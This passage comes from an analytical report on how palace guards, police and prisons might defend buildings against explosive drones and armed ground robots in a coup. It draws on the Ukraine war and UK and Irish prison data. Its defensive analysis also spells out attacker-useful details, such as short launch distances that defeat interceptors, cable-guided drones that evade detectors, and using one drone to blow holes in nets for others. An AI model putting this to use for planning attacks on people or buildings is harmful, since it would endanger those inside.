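Nine out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were only 60 per cent, a trial of ten drones would still give nine or more hits about one time in twenty. Heading is also a far better shot than most guards, and he knew drones were coming. Norma's own product page, *AD-LER*, gives an effective range of up to 100 m, well beyond the distances in the trial.

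Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade got much worse results around the same time. In a simulated FPV attack, its soldiers compared standard and anti-drone ammunition in several kinds of gun, including shotguns. Most of the drones stayed in the air, and some flew on after being damaged, according to a news report quoted in Isegoria's *In the majority of cases, not only was the FPV not downed* (2024). In the one case where an anti-drone charge hit, the drone crashed and burned, narrowly missing the shooter.

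The two tests contradict each other less than they seem to. The brigade tried a mixture of guns and cartridges, many of them unsuitable, and its only reported hit with anti-drone ammunition did bring the drone down. The tests also used different shooters, which probably affected the results. The brigade's test is more useful for judging what happens when soldiers fire whatever they have, as most police officers would at the start of a coup.

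Rem870's tests fall between the two. Lead pellets worked consistently to around 40 m. The longest success with lead, at 70 m, was luck, since a single pellet cut a motor's wiring. Tungsten brought drones down at 36, 54 and 63 m. In many tests, however, the shooters stopped the drone only at 20 to 30 m, close enough for the wreck to reach them.

Bradley and Rem870 disagree about whether ordinary shotgun ammunition works against drones. In the report that Isegoria quotes, Bradley thinks sporting cartridges can hardly damage an FPV drone at any range, while Rem870 found that standard hunting loads often beat cartridges marketed for drones. Bradley has a commercial interest because it sells tungsten ammunition, but the two may also be thinking of different cartridges. Clay-target shooters use small, soft pellets, and the hunting loads that Rem870 recommends have much larger ones. A guard unit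 could find out what works in its own guns in an afternoon, with a few old drones and a safe range.

The Italian gunmaker Benelli tested its anti-drone shotgun for two days and reported reliable results inside 50 m and occasional hits at 80 to 100 m, according to Army Recognition's *Benelli's new M4 A.I. Drone Guardian shotgun helps stop FPV drones*. Benelli has an interest in the outcome, but its reliable range is close to Rem870's figure.

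### Turning a rifle into a small shotgun

Guards already carry rifles, so a cartridge that makes a rifle fire several projectiles would save them from carrying a second gun. Russian soldiers have improvised such rounds by replacing the bullet with a few pellets, but the rounds performed badly. A Ukrainian unit showed a Mavic, a common consumer camera drone, that one of them had hit. The pellets had failed to pierce the plastic casing in several places, and the drone was ready to fly again once its crew had inspected it, according to Militarnyi's *Shotgun Cartridges for AK Rifles Show Limited Effectiveness Against Drones*. If the pellets cannot break a Mavic, they have little chance against an FPV drone.

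Factory-made rounds have done better. In tests with the Italian Army, an early version of a round by the manufacturer Fiocchi stopped a small, agile FPV drone at 30 to 40 m, and the final prototype brought down a DJI drone at 60 to 65 m. According to EDR Magazine's *Fiocchi adds a new 5.56x45 SJ 77 MB DD W-BITE C-UAS munition*, each engagement takes five to ten rounds, depending on the shooter. US Navy weapons engineers reported a 92 per cent success rate against drone targets for their own multi-projectile round in a demonstration in Indiana, according to NAVSEA, the command they work for. A developer's demonstration is weaker evidence than a soldier's experience under attack, but these rounds could still be the easiest improvement for a palace guard, who would only have to change magazines.

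### Shotgunners in the war

Ukraine's special forces studied how Russian troops use shotguns against drones and put the guns' maximum effective range at 50 to 75 m, and only against slow, low-flying targets. According to their analysis, summarised in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian SOF analyzes Russia's use of shotguns to protect against FPV drones*, every Russian vehicle near the front and every infantry group needs its own shooter. The shooters work alongside jammers and carry detectors that can pick up a drone up to 1,000 m away. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 36 seconds, which is enough time to take cover or raise a gun. The detectors don't pick up cable-guided drones, so there is no warning until somebody sees or hears one.

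Soldiers have shot down many drones in combat. In International Legion's *Between life and death*, foreign volunteers in the open back of a pickup, some of them wounded, shot down an FPV drone that was chasing them. Soldiers have shown Rem870 videos of other successes and piles of wrecked drones. But shooters who miss are less likely to publish a video, so a guard commander cannot use these cases to estimate what share of drones would get through.

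Both armies concluded that soldiers given shotguns also needed training. The Russians built realistic training centres and brought in civilian sport-shooting instructors. Several hundred Ukrainian soldiers completed one battalion's course in seven months, according to Online.ua's *Ukraine has invented an unusual way to destroy Russian FPV drones*. Soldiers who have learned to hold a rifle still on a stationary target must learn to keep the gun swinging while they fire at a moving drone. Rem870 says that stopping the swing is the most common cause of a miss. The blog suggests about 250 practice rounds on clay targets and real FPV drones, which would take a few days for somebody who already handles guns.

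In *Golden Dome's Innermost Layer*, Burgess (2026) argues that the US Air Force should train its base guards in the same way. He writes that Curtis LeMay, who later led the service, had his bomber crews shoot clay targets before the Second World War and saw their aerial gunnery scores rise by 300 per cent. The story rests on LeMay's recollection, and Burgess belongs to the Air Force's shooting team, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies have reached the same view in combat.

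Poor light makes all of this harder, and many attacks come at dawn, at dusk or at night. Army Recognition's *Russia Issues Shotguns to Infantry Units as Emergency Defense Against Drone Attacks* reports that Russia's modified shotguns can take night-vision equipment, but the optics do not always reach the front. Government buildings have mains electricity and could have floodlights, which infantry in a trench cannot use. Plotters who control the power station could cut the supply, so the guards would want a generator.

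### Drones that hunt drones

Radar or other sensors must find the target and give its position and course before a crew launches an interceptor drone. The crew sends the interceptor towards a meeting point, and a pilot steers the last stretch through its camera, sometimes with help from software. The interceptor then rams the target or explodes beside it. Some interceptors carry a gun instead. By January 2025 one Ukrainian brigade had destroyed more than 20 Russian drones with a shotgun mounted on a drone, according to Militarnyi's *30th Brigade's shotgun drone destroyed over 20 Russian UAVs*. Ukraine's Presidential Brigade has tested the same idea.

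Ukraine began using interceptors on a large scale in 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that their combat flights rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, and that by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then turned to jet-powered versions of the Shahed, a winged attack drone with a range of hundreds of kilometres. It launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell.

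In October Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The rate was 89 per cent for propeller-driven models and 66 per cent for jets. In one week of late November, the rate for jets reached 77 per cent (Vivdych, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 2026). These totals include kills by missiles, aircraft, jammers and truck-mounted gun crews, so they do not measure interceptor drones alone.

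Speed explains much of the gap between the two models. Lange, who tests such drones, gives the example of an interceptor at 250 km/h meeting a jet drone at 400 km/h head-on. Their closing speed is 650 km/h, and the pilot has to steer a shoebox-sized craft into an area of about half a square metre. Against an FPV drone at 100 km/h, the closing speed drops to 350 km/h, but the target is smaller and can dodge.

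The bigger problem for guards is that they get little warning. A Shahed flies for hours through a country full of sensors, but an FPV drone launched 2 km from a palace arrives in 72 seconds. If the guards need 30 seconds to detect it and launch, an interceptor at 250 km/h could in principle meet it about 800 m from the building. If the plotter launches from a flat 200 m away, the drone arrives in seven seconds, before the guards can launch an interceptor. Each interceptor also normally occupies a pilot until it hits or misses, so a few crews could not deal with 50 drones arriving within a minute.

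Interceptors would be more useful against drones that stay out of shotgun range, such as relay drones and multi-rotor bombers, which can release their load from 150 m up. Both tend to hover or fly slowly, which gives a crew time to reach them. Attackers can counter interceptors too. Some Russian drones now carry net guns to use against them, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones* (2026).

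A government could not protect a palace just by storing interceptor drones there. The pilots need practice, a working radar feed and someone to tell them which drones are friendly. LB.ua's *Сам дрон це лише патрон* ("The drone itself is only a cartridge", 2026) follows crews learning to use Merops, an American interceptor system, in a training project run by the Ukrainian charity Dignitas. The project's head says that several companies asked for help testing interceptors that turned out not to fly properly. The project also trains local volunteer units, so the pilots need not be career soldiers.

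### Guards, police officers and hunters

Palace guards are the best placed to use shotguns, because they know their building, can practise there, and can shoot from behind a parapet or thick wall, while infantry in Ukraine may have only a ditch. Benelli sells a long-barrelled version of its anti-drone gun for ministries and police stations. The main drawback is the number of guards needed. Reardon judges that a soldier watching for drones with a shotgun can probably do little else. One shooter on each of a building's four sides, with a relief for each, would take eight of the 33 guards in the reference case away from the doors.

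Even good shooters have trouble with several drones at once. If two arrive together from different directions, one shooter can fire at only one of them. At two or three shots per drone, a semi-automatic shotgun holding eight cartridges is empty after three or four drones. Guards who expect several drones would do better to fire from cover and keep the leader deep inside the building than to stand in the open and try to hit them all.

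Police officers would arrive less well equipped, but some European forces already practise shooting drones with ordinary shotguns around stadiums and other sensitive sites, according to Army Recognition. An officer who has practised with such a gun and common ammunition has a good chance against a camera drone, and some chance against an FPV drone within 30 or 40 m. Without practice, an officer's gunfire would mainly make the plotters' pilots more careful. Rem870 notes that pilots who meet no gunfire fly slowly and even toy with their targets.

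Civilian hunters may be the best shots of the three, since Rem870 found that hunters and clay shooters made the most effective drone shooters in Ukraine. But guards at a besieged presidential palace couldn't tell which side a man running towards it with a shotgun was on, and the plotters could use the presence of armed civilians in a crowd as an excuse to fire on it. A government that wanted the hunters' skills would have to enrol them beforehand, as reservists under police command or as instructors for the guards.

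A crowd also limits where guards can safely shoot. Burgess argues that shotguns suit built-up areas because stray pellets slow down quickly and usually fall harmlessly, whereas rifle bullets can come down several streets away. The falling drone is more dangerous than the pellets. If a pellet disables one motor, the others may speed up and send the drone in an unpredictable direction. Its battery can burn fiercely, and its explosive charge may go off when it lands. Guards who shoot a drone 50 m from the façade protect the people inside, but if the square is full, they may bring it down on their supporters.

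## What do nets achieve, and what have prisons learned?

A net needs no marksman, radar or electricity, and it works equally well against radio-controlled, cable-controlled and autonomous drones. Ukraine has hung nets over more than 2,200 km of road. Irish and British prisons have used them for longer, and they have the longest available record of lightly armed staff defending against drones under peacetime law.

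### How a net stops a drone, and how drones get through

When a four-rotor drone flies into a net, the cord tangles in its propellers and stops them, so the drone hangs there or falls. If it carries an explosive, the net may set it off, but some way short of the target.

A net helps protect people indoors even if it sets off a drone's charge only a couple of metres outside the window. Fragments from a small charge spread out as they fly, so doubling the distance cuts the number that hit any one person by about three quarters. For somebody sitting 2 m inside a window, a net 2 m outside it increases the distance to the explosion from 2 m to 4 m, compared with a drone that explodes against the glass. The wall stops many of the remaining fragments. Charges designed to pierce armour are harder to stop this way, because they throw a narrow jet of metal forwards that may still cross the gap and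 go through brick.

Drones can get past nets in several ways. In 2018 wardens at Wheatfield Prison in Dublin found Chinese takeaway containers in a yard bin and concluded that a drone had got through the nets overhead, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Drone drops takeaway to prison yard* (2018). A net over a road has to be open at both ends to let vehicles in, and drones can enter the same way. One drone can also blow a hole in a net for others to fly through. Daly's *Russia’s Retrograde “Net Tunnels,” the Latest Frontline Tactic Against Ukrainian Drones* suggests that Ukrainian drones that drop burning thermite could probably destroy a net altogether.

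Daly cites the news site Defense Express, which thought that Russia's nets could not guarantee protection but might still help by making Ukraine use more drones on each target. The number of extra drones needed depends on whether several can fly through the same hole. In the reference case, 50 drones attack each building. If every successful attack takes one drone to open the net and another to fly through, the 50 drones can make at most 25 attacks. If the first drone opens a hole that all the others can use, 49 get a chance to attack. The real figure probably lies in between, because each pilot has to find the hole through a camera and steer the drone through it. Guards can also see the hole, and a drone that slows down to line up with it is an easier shot for a guard with a shotgun.

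### Ukraine's netted roads

Russian drones hunt vehicles 15 to 30 km behind the front, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026) reports that the nets are the reason anything can move there. Ukraine's State Special Transport Service, a military engineering body, began installing them in April 2025. It had covered 534 km by the end of that year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The State Special Transport Service set up more than 534 km*. The total had passed 2,200 km by mid-November 2026, according to UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026) ("More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection installed on Ukraine's frontline roads").

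That is much less than the government wanted. In February 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, set a target of 4,000 km by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Ukraine to cover 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone nets by year-end* (2026). Judging by the two totals, the service built only about 1,700 km in the first ten and a half months of 2026, or a little over 5 km a day. In February Fedorov had spoken of 12 km a day and planned 20 km a day for March.

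The crews spend some of their time on repairs. In February they put up 125 km of new netting and restored another 55 km of protective structures, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine ramps up road protection from Russian drone attacks, defense minister says* (2026). They repaired nearly 1 km for every 2 km of new net, even though much of the network was less than a year old. If a government put nets over its ministries and didn't maintain them, the nets would probably have holes by the time anyone attacked.

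The ministry counts kilometres of net but doesn't compare the share of vehicles that drones destroy on a road before and after nets go up, so the best evidence that the nets work is indirect. Soldiers and drivers use the roads, Russia has built its own tunnels, including a 2 km one between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and Ukraine keeps paying for more. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* that a strategy running to 2028 makes protecting routes from drones a national priority. Armies sometimes keep spending on things that don't work, but both sides in this war have quickly dropped many failed ideas.

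Nets also protect a road more easily than a palace. A truck is moving and spends only a few minutes under the net, and the pilot has to find a way in before it leaves. A president's office doesn't move, so plotters could photograph its nets for weeks beforehand and pick the weakest corner.

Palaces, on the other hand, need very little net. If each of the six buildings in the reference case had 400 m of outside wall, the total would be 2.4 km, less than half of what Ukraine's crews put up in an average day. This comparison somewhat understates the work, because a ministry's façade is taller than a truck and more awkward to work on. But neither the amount of material nor the skill required would prevent a government from netting its buildings in advance, though it could not do so after the first drone appeared.

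### Roofs, shutters and closed doors

A building already gives much of the protection that a net does. An FPV drone can fly through an open window, or one that an earlier drone has broken, but not through a wall. Closed steel shutters or a grille set off the charge outside the room. The explosion may destroy them, but the attacker still needs at least one extra drone for each window, as with a net. Shutters also hide the room, so a pilot who can't see which of 80 windows the president is behind has to guess or use drones to find out.

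A closed door at the end of a corridor may stop a drone that has got through the net and the shutters, because the drone can't turn a handle and its radio link or cable has to get past more walls and corners than in the street. However, the pilot could use the drone to blow the door open for the next one.

The safest place for the president is probably a windowless room on a middle floor, with at least two solid walls between it and the street. The top floor has only the roof above it, and a tiled roof on timber is much weaker than a concrete slab. The ground floor is a poor choice because of ground robots. The room would also need a wired line to a broadcaster so that the president could still address the country.

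Guards can't run round a large building closing shutters in the minute or so before an FPV drone arrives, so they would have to close them every evening or fit motors. None of this protects people much against larger winged drones such as the Shahed, which carries tens of kilograms of explosive, enough to bring down part of an ordinary office building.

### Drones over prisons

In the summer of 2014, a drone carrying a package of drugs on a string flew into the exercise yard at Wheatfield prison. It hit a wire that the prison had put up to stop helicopters, according to The Irish Times' *Drone used in attempted drug drop at Dublin’s Mountjoy Prison*. Smugglers have improved since then, and drones now bring drugs, phones and weapons to cell windows, often at night, in loads of up to 1.3 kg.

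Prison staff in England and Wales recorded 122 drone sightings in 2019 and 1,063 in 2023, a rise of about 770 per cent. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, took these numbers from a freedom of information release. The later figures come from HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service, and IET's *Steel grilles fitted to 13,000 prison windows to block drone smuggling*.

| Period | Recorded drone incidents, England and Wales |
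|---|---|
| 2019 | 122 |
| 2021 | 248 |
| 2023 | 1,063 |
| Year to March 2024 | 1,196 |
| Year to March 2025 | 1,712 |
| Year to March 2026 | 1,497 |

These figures count only drones that staff saw. They exclude drones that staff only heard, and they count several drones seen together as one incident. HMPPS warns that a rise may only reflect more thorough reporting, and that nobody should attribute a trend to any single security measure.

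Still, the latest year's 13 per cent fall came as the government was spending much more on the problem. In 2025–26 it put over £40 million into physical security at 34 prisons, the minister Jake Richards told parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prisons* (2026). About £10 million of that was specifically for anti-drone measures such as outside netting and stronger windows, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK to adopt Ukraine’s battle-tested C-UAS tactics to tackle prison smuggling*, though news stories often describe the whole sum as anti-drone spending. In June 2026 the government added £35 million, which includes heavy steel grilles for prison windows.

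Although there were fewer drones, staff found drugs 26,630 times in the year to March 2026, 1 per cent more than the year before and the highest figure on record. They may simply have searched harder. But HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) says that the packages have become larger, and if each flight carries more, the number of flights is a poorer measure of how much gets in.

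There is almost no before-and-after evidence on nets and grilles. The National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) found that nobody had evaluated how well anti-smuggling measures worked, nationally or at any single prison. HMPPS can't reliably estimate how much contraband comes in, so it has no baseline for measuring improvement.

The closest thing to a measured result comes from Long Lartin, a high-security prison in Worcestershire. Drone sightings there fell by 81 per cent between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Response to the 2025 HMP Long Lartin IMB annual report* (2026). The ministry credits several agencies working together, supported by recent spending on wires and netting. But the prison also temporarily closed a wing that was vulnerable to drones, according to Professional Security's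 *Steel grilles for jail cell windows*, and the closure may explain some of the fall. The prison's volunteer monitors agree that drone activity fell in 2025, but report in the Independent Monitoring Board's *Long Lartin IMB 2025 annual report* (2026) that staff were still finding an "unacceptable quantity" of illicit items.

There is even less evidence from Ireland. *Drones used in bids to drop drugs and weapons into Irish prisons* (Mc Donagh, 2025) reports that smugglers tried to use drones 505 times in roughly a year from July 2024, although the prison service had spent €5 million on nets over exercise yards. This shows that nets don't deter smugglers, but not how many of the 505 packages reached a prisoner, which the nets are meant to prevent.

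People who run prisons disagree about nets. Tom Wheatley, president of the Prison Governors Association, says that netting, wires and grilles make it "almost impossible" to get contraband in, according to LBC's *Attempts to stop drone deliveries to prisons hindered by weak Victorian walls*. Mark Fairhurst, who chairs the prison officers' union, told Professional Security that they may help in isolated areas but don't match the scale of the threat. Wheatley probably means a prison with all of these in good repair, which few have. The audit office lists the windows and netting in many prisons as ineffective against drones, and inspectors keep finding torn nets that nobody has replaced.

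American prisons mostly rely on detecting drones because the law and technical difficulties leave them few other options, according to a brief from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. South Carolina has hung nets 50 feet (15 m) high at its prisons and bought detectors that locate a drone's pilot. A net on poles stops people from throwing parcels over the fence, but a drone can fly over it unless the net also covers the yard. In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general questioned vendors' claims about their counter-drone equipment. In Ireland, the president of the prison officers' association said the prison service had bought interceptor drones it never used and anti-drone technology that didn't work, The Journal (2024) reported.

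### Why the defences so often fail

Manchester prison shows how long a simple job can take. HMPPS approved money for secure windows and netting there in 2021. In 2025 it told the audit office that the work would take another seven years, partly because the building is listed, which restricts changes to its exterior. When inspectors returned in January 2026, they found "very little progress", according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Drugs, violence and poor regime remain serious threats to stability* (2026). Half of the prisoners they surveyed said drugs were easy to get, and 38 per cent of mandatory drug tests were positive.

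A plan to put up nets at Pentonville prison in London stopped because the bricks were too soft to hold them. Presidential palaces and parliaments are often older than Pentonville and at least as well protected by heritage law. Their keepers would also have to accept nets across a famous façade to guard against an attack that has never happened. Even HMPPS, which had hundreds of real flights as evidence, recorded rising numbers for six years before it added drones to its risk register, with the maximum score, in January 2025.

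Prisoners and smugglers also attacked the defences. Some men at Manchester burned holes in supposedly secure windows to keep receiving deliveries, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Drones dropping drugs and weapons into high security prisons*. Others threatened the contractors fitting the windows, and the contractors' families. Ireland has started to install yard nets that can withstand fire-bombing, a minister said in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 129, 130* (2025). In November 2025 the British government offered a £60,000 prize for ways to detect drones that criminals had designed to evade the detectors already on sale.

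An HMPPS evaluation found that better searches at prison gates pushed some smugglers towards using drones or throwing packages over the wall. Plotters could similarly switch targets. If guards put nets and shutters on the president's residence but leave parliament and the main broadcaster unprotected, plotters can send their drones there instead.

Prison staff can also be corrupted. HMPPS received 113,000 intelligence reports about staff corruption in 2024, 17 per cent more than the year before, and its counter-corruption unit opened 79 cases in the first three months of 2025. A report is only a suspicion, and one officer may be the subject of many. But criminals have clearly turned some vetted staff using only money and threats. A coup plotter can also offer promotion, a ministry or safety after the coup. One guard who leaves a shutter open or unlocks a door to the roof could make much of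 the netting useless.

Detecting a drone helps only if someone acts on it. In February 2025 someone spotted a drone flying from a car park in Manchester. Police arrived and arrested four men, and shortly afterwards the drone came back and landed nearby with a package of suspected drugs, according to the regional organised crime unit. The police were close enough to reach the car park while the drone was still in the air, but often they are not. "We don't police the airspace," a senior Manchester detective said, as quoted in The Independent's *Prisons unable to keep up with crisis of drones delivering drugs*.

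If palace guards located a drone pilot in a flat three streets away, they would need a loyal patrol that was free and able to get there. It would help to arrange this beforehand, because all 33 guards in the reference case are already assigned to defend a building. Reaching the flat could stop many drones if their operators were all inside. But radio detectors would miss a pilot who controlled a drone through a cable.

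### How a coup would differ

Smugglers want to deliver packages unnoticed. Most fly at night, keep away from officers and give up on a prison that has become too difficult. Some of the fall in sightings at Long Lartin probably came from smugglers giving up or going elsewhere. Plotters want to be seen, and would accept losing many drones to get a few through on live television. Arresting one pilot would not stop the others, so a net around a palace would have to withstand repeated attempts.

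The scale also differs. Prisons across England and Wales together recorded about four drone incidents a day in the latest year. At that rate, they would take about ten weeks to record as many incidents as there are drones in the reference case, which has 300, and 50 of those drones might reach one building within a few minutes. A prison can repair a torn net before the next delivery, though many fail to, while guards under attack would have to manage with whatever was left of theirs.

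Stopping nine drones in ten greatly cuts a prison's drug supply, but it isn't enough for a palace attacked by 50 explosive drones, because five would still get in. Weight is no obstacle, since a 1.3 kg charge is enough to kill people in a room.

Prison windows fail so often because the prisoners behind them want the drones to get through. They break the glass, burn through the plastic, reach out for parcels, and bribe or frighten anyone who tries to stop them. People in a presidential palace or ministry would want to keep drones out, so the nets and grilles that failed at Manchester might hold up better there, as long as everyone inside was loyal.

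## How are ground robots stopped in war?

Small explosive drones seem to destroy more ground robots in Ukraine than anything else does, and mines probably come second. Both work well against a slow machine on a long drive through open country. Guards in a capital would have rifles, thick walls and a good view of the street, but few have drone pilots, and they could hardly lay mines in city streets.

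### What destroys a ground robot

Mines, FPV drones, gunfire, broken links and difficult terrain all frequently destroy Ukrainian robots, according to Bidochko, who does not rank them. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a robot commander in Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, blames FPV drones and mines for the machines' shorter lives. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites an officer who blames Russian drones and rough ground. Drones appear in all three accounts, which is the best reason to rank them first, but none includes percentages.

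Around the start of October 2025, Russian troops near Pokrovsk drove a Kurier, a tracked robot with an automatic grenade launcher, onto flat ground close to Ukrainian positions. A Ukrainian drone crew on patrol spotted it, and pilots then destroyed it with FPV drones, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). The patrol mattered as much as the FPV pilots, because FPV drones don't have enough battery life to search for targets.

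Ground robots are slow, which gives drone crews plenty of time to attack them. Bidochko says they typically travel at up to 15 km/h and many supply routes are 15 to 20 km long, so a trip takes at least an hour even without stops. The robot that fetched the wounded soldier near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to cover about 24 km. It finished the trip despite being hit by an FPV drone, so one hit does not always stop a robot. Armour would help, but it adds weight, cost and heat, and heat makes a robot easier to find with a thermal camera. Ukraine has mostly preferred light robots that it can replace quickly.

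Mines immobilise ground robots in Ukraine without needing a pilot, and jamming does not affect the mines. But robots can clear mines. During Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in September and October 2026, they cleared 30 km in two nights without losses, according to UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi*. Guards would need another way to stop robots, because a government can't mine a public square in case somebody attempts a coup.

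None of the three lists includes artillery. Gunners would struggle to hit one small moving vehicle, and shells landing near a palace would endanger the people inside.

Gunfire is the most relevant defence for guards, who already carry rifles, but there is little evidence about it. Bidochko lists it among the frequent causes of loss without saying how many shots it takes or from what distance. A bullet may stop a robot without destroying it, by breaking the camera the operator sees through. But soldiers have to notice the robot first, and many run on quiet electric motors. Near Novoselivka, a Ukrainian robot carrying explosives crept through grass and branches towards three Russian soldiers. One of them heard something and turned, but the robot reached them and exploded, killing one and wounding another, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*. An FPV drone then killed the third.

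A lost control link or difficult terrain can end a ground robot's mission even if nothing hits it. Craters, clay, undergrowth and ruins stop robots that did well on a test range. One Ukrainian battalion's robots failed to reach wounded soldiers in four out of five attempts, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*. Some of those robots may have returned intact, so the figure is not a loss rate.

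### From fifteen missions to three

The Khartiia commander told Mukhina that the robots once lasted 12 to 15 missions each. By August 2026, near Kupiansk, they lasted three or four.

If a robot faces the same risk of destruction on every mission, the average number of missions it starts, including its last, is 1 divided by that risk. An average of 12 to 15 missions therefore means a loss rate of about 7 to 8 per cent per mission, and an average of three or four means 25 to 33 per cent.

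| Average missions per robot | Loss rate per mission | Left of 100 robots after one mission | Left after five missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.7% | 93 | 71 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 92 | 65 |
| 4 | 25% | 75 | 24 |
| 3 | 33% | 67 | 13 |

The commander gave round figures. If they exclude the mission on which the robot was lost, the recent loss rate would be 20 to 25 per cent. Either way, the risk has tripled or quadrupled.

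It is hard to tell whether Kupiansk is typical. Ukrainian robots carried out 25,143 missions in August 2026, more than three times as many as in January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. A loss rate of 8 per cent would mean about 2,000 robots lost that month, and 25 per cent about 6,300. Even the higher number may be plausible, since it works out at roughly one robot a day for each of the 230 units that were using them in May. One brigade reported losing two to five a day in late 2025, according to a manufacturer whom Bidochko cites.

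A Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions while six robots sent to fetch him were lost, one after another. The seventh brought him back after a 64 km journey.

Losing a quarter to a third of its robots on every trip is a serious problem for a supply unit, which has to reuse them, but plotters may need each robot only once. In the reference case, losses at the Kupiansk rate would leave 67 to 75 of the 100 ground robots, or 11 or 12 at each building. Unless guards can stop a considerably larger share, the robots will still outnumber any guards posted at the doors.

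### Two counts of Russian losses

Ukraine also publishes figures for the Russian robots it destroys, but its two counts don't match. Ukrainian drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 between January and 24 November 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* ("Uncrewed-systems units have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots this year") (2026). *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the General Staff, the army's headquarters, had listed only 3,213 since 2022, which is 860 fewer over nearly five years.

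The simplest explanation is that they count different things. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026), an earlier release in the same series, includes robots that drones "destroyed or knocked out". A Russian crew can recover and repair a robot with a broken track, and a Ukrainian pilot can then hit it again, so one robot could account for two hits. The General Staff may list only robots that it considers destroyed. It may also have counted some of them as ordinary vehicles before it began listing robots separately.

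Incentives could widen the gap. The ministry takes its numbers from Delta, the software Ukrainian units use to plan and record operations. Bidochko describes how units earn points for verified results and exchange the points for equipment. This gives them a good reason to record every hit.

Neither count gives a loss rate, because neither includes the number of missions Russian robots attempted. The ministry's monthly figure fell from 460 in January to 215 in March and rose to 511 in August. Ukrainian pilots may have improved over the summer, or Russia may have sent more robots. The ministry also leaves out robots that drove over mines or broke down, so its figures can't show what share of all losses drones cause. Ukraine says the losses have forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. If so, destroying robots made the attacker use more people, at least in that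 war.

### Twenty-eight robots and no soldiers

The closest thing to a real test of a robot-only attack took place near Lyman in the autumn of 2026. Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions, with no infantry, and the Russians say they repelled them, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, published on 6 November. The robots were of three kinds:

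| Robots | Weapon | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Two AT4 anti-tank launchers each | Hitting fortified positions and vehicles |
| 2 | A Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher each | Keeping the defenders under fire |
| 8 | An explosive charge | Driving up to the defenders and exploding |

The attack hit part of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near a river that is important for Russian supply in the area, according to the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal. The grenade launchers have a range of up to 2,200 m. Russian sources said that massed FPV drones and munitions dropped from the air stopped the robots.

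Neither Defense Express nor 24 Kanal reports how far each of the 28 robots got or what stopped it. Some may have reached the Russian trenches, and others may have lost their links or got stuck in the mud before any drone found them. The details come mostly from Russian Telegram channels, which had a reason to advertise a success. But 24 Kanal advises viewing the results soberly, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won "this time".

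Axe doubts that the defeat matters much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. 24 Kanal regards the attack as a victory of sorts, because no Ukrainian soldiers were there to be killed. Both points make sense for an army that is short of soldiers and can soon try again, but coup plotters whose first attack fails on camera probably won't get a second chance.

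Twenty-eight robots is also more than the 16 or 17 that would attack each building in the reference case, so attacking with that many does not guarantee success against a prepared defender.

An earlier attack by Khartiia went better. About 50 aerial drones took part alongside the ground robots, according to The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by 404 Media. Russian FPV drones dived at the robots and nearly destroyed one, which fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. The Ukrainians took the position, and soldiers then went in to secure it. A US Army assessment of Khartiia's robot-only assault recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones, Bidochko reports. The plotters in the reference case would have three aerial drones for every ground robot.

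### How much depends on the defenders' drones

About six weeks before the 28 robots failed, the same corps sent armoured vehicles against heavy Russian fortifications in the same sector. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the vehicles arrived without coming under drone attack. The Institute for the Study of War reads this as a sign that Ukraine had gained an advantage over Russia in drones there.

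An armoured vehicle is a bigger target than a ground robot, and only one of the two groups arrived untouched. The obvious difference is whether the defenders had working drones. The comparison is imperfect because Operation Vivaldi was a large offensive with infantry, but it suggests that the loss rates from Ukraine describe robots facing an army with drone crews on watch day and night. A commander told DW that the Russians actively "hunt" ground robots on the Kupiansk front, and this brigade sends its own out at night.

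Guards without such crews would probably stop fewer robots than the Russians did near Lyman. They would have to rely mostly on rifles, shotguns and solid obstacles.

### Robots that hold ground and take prisoners

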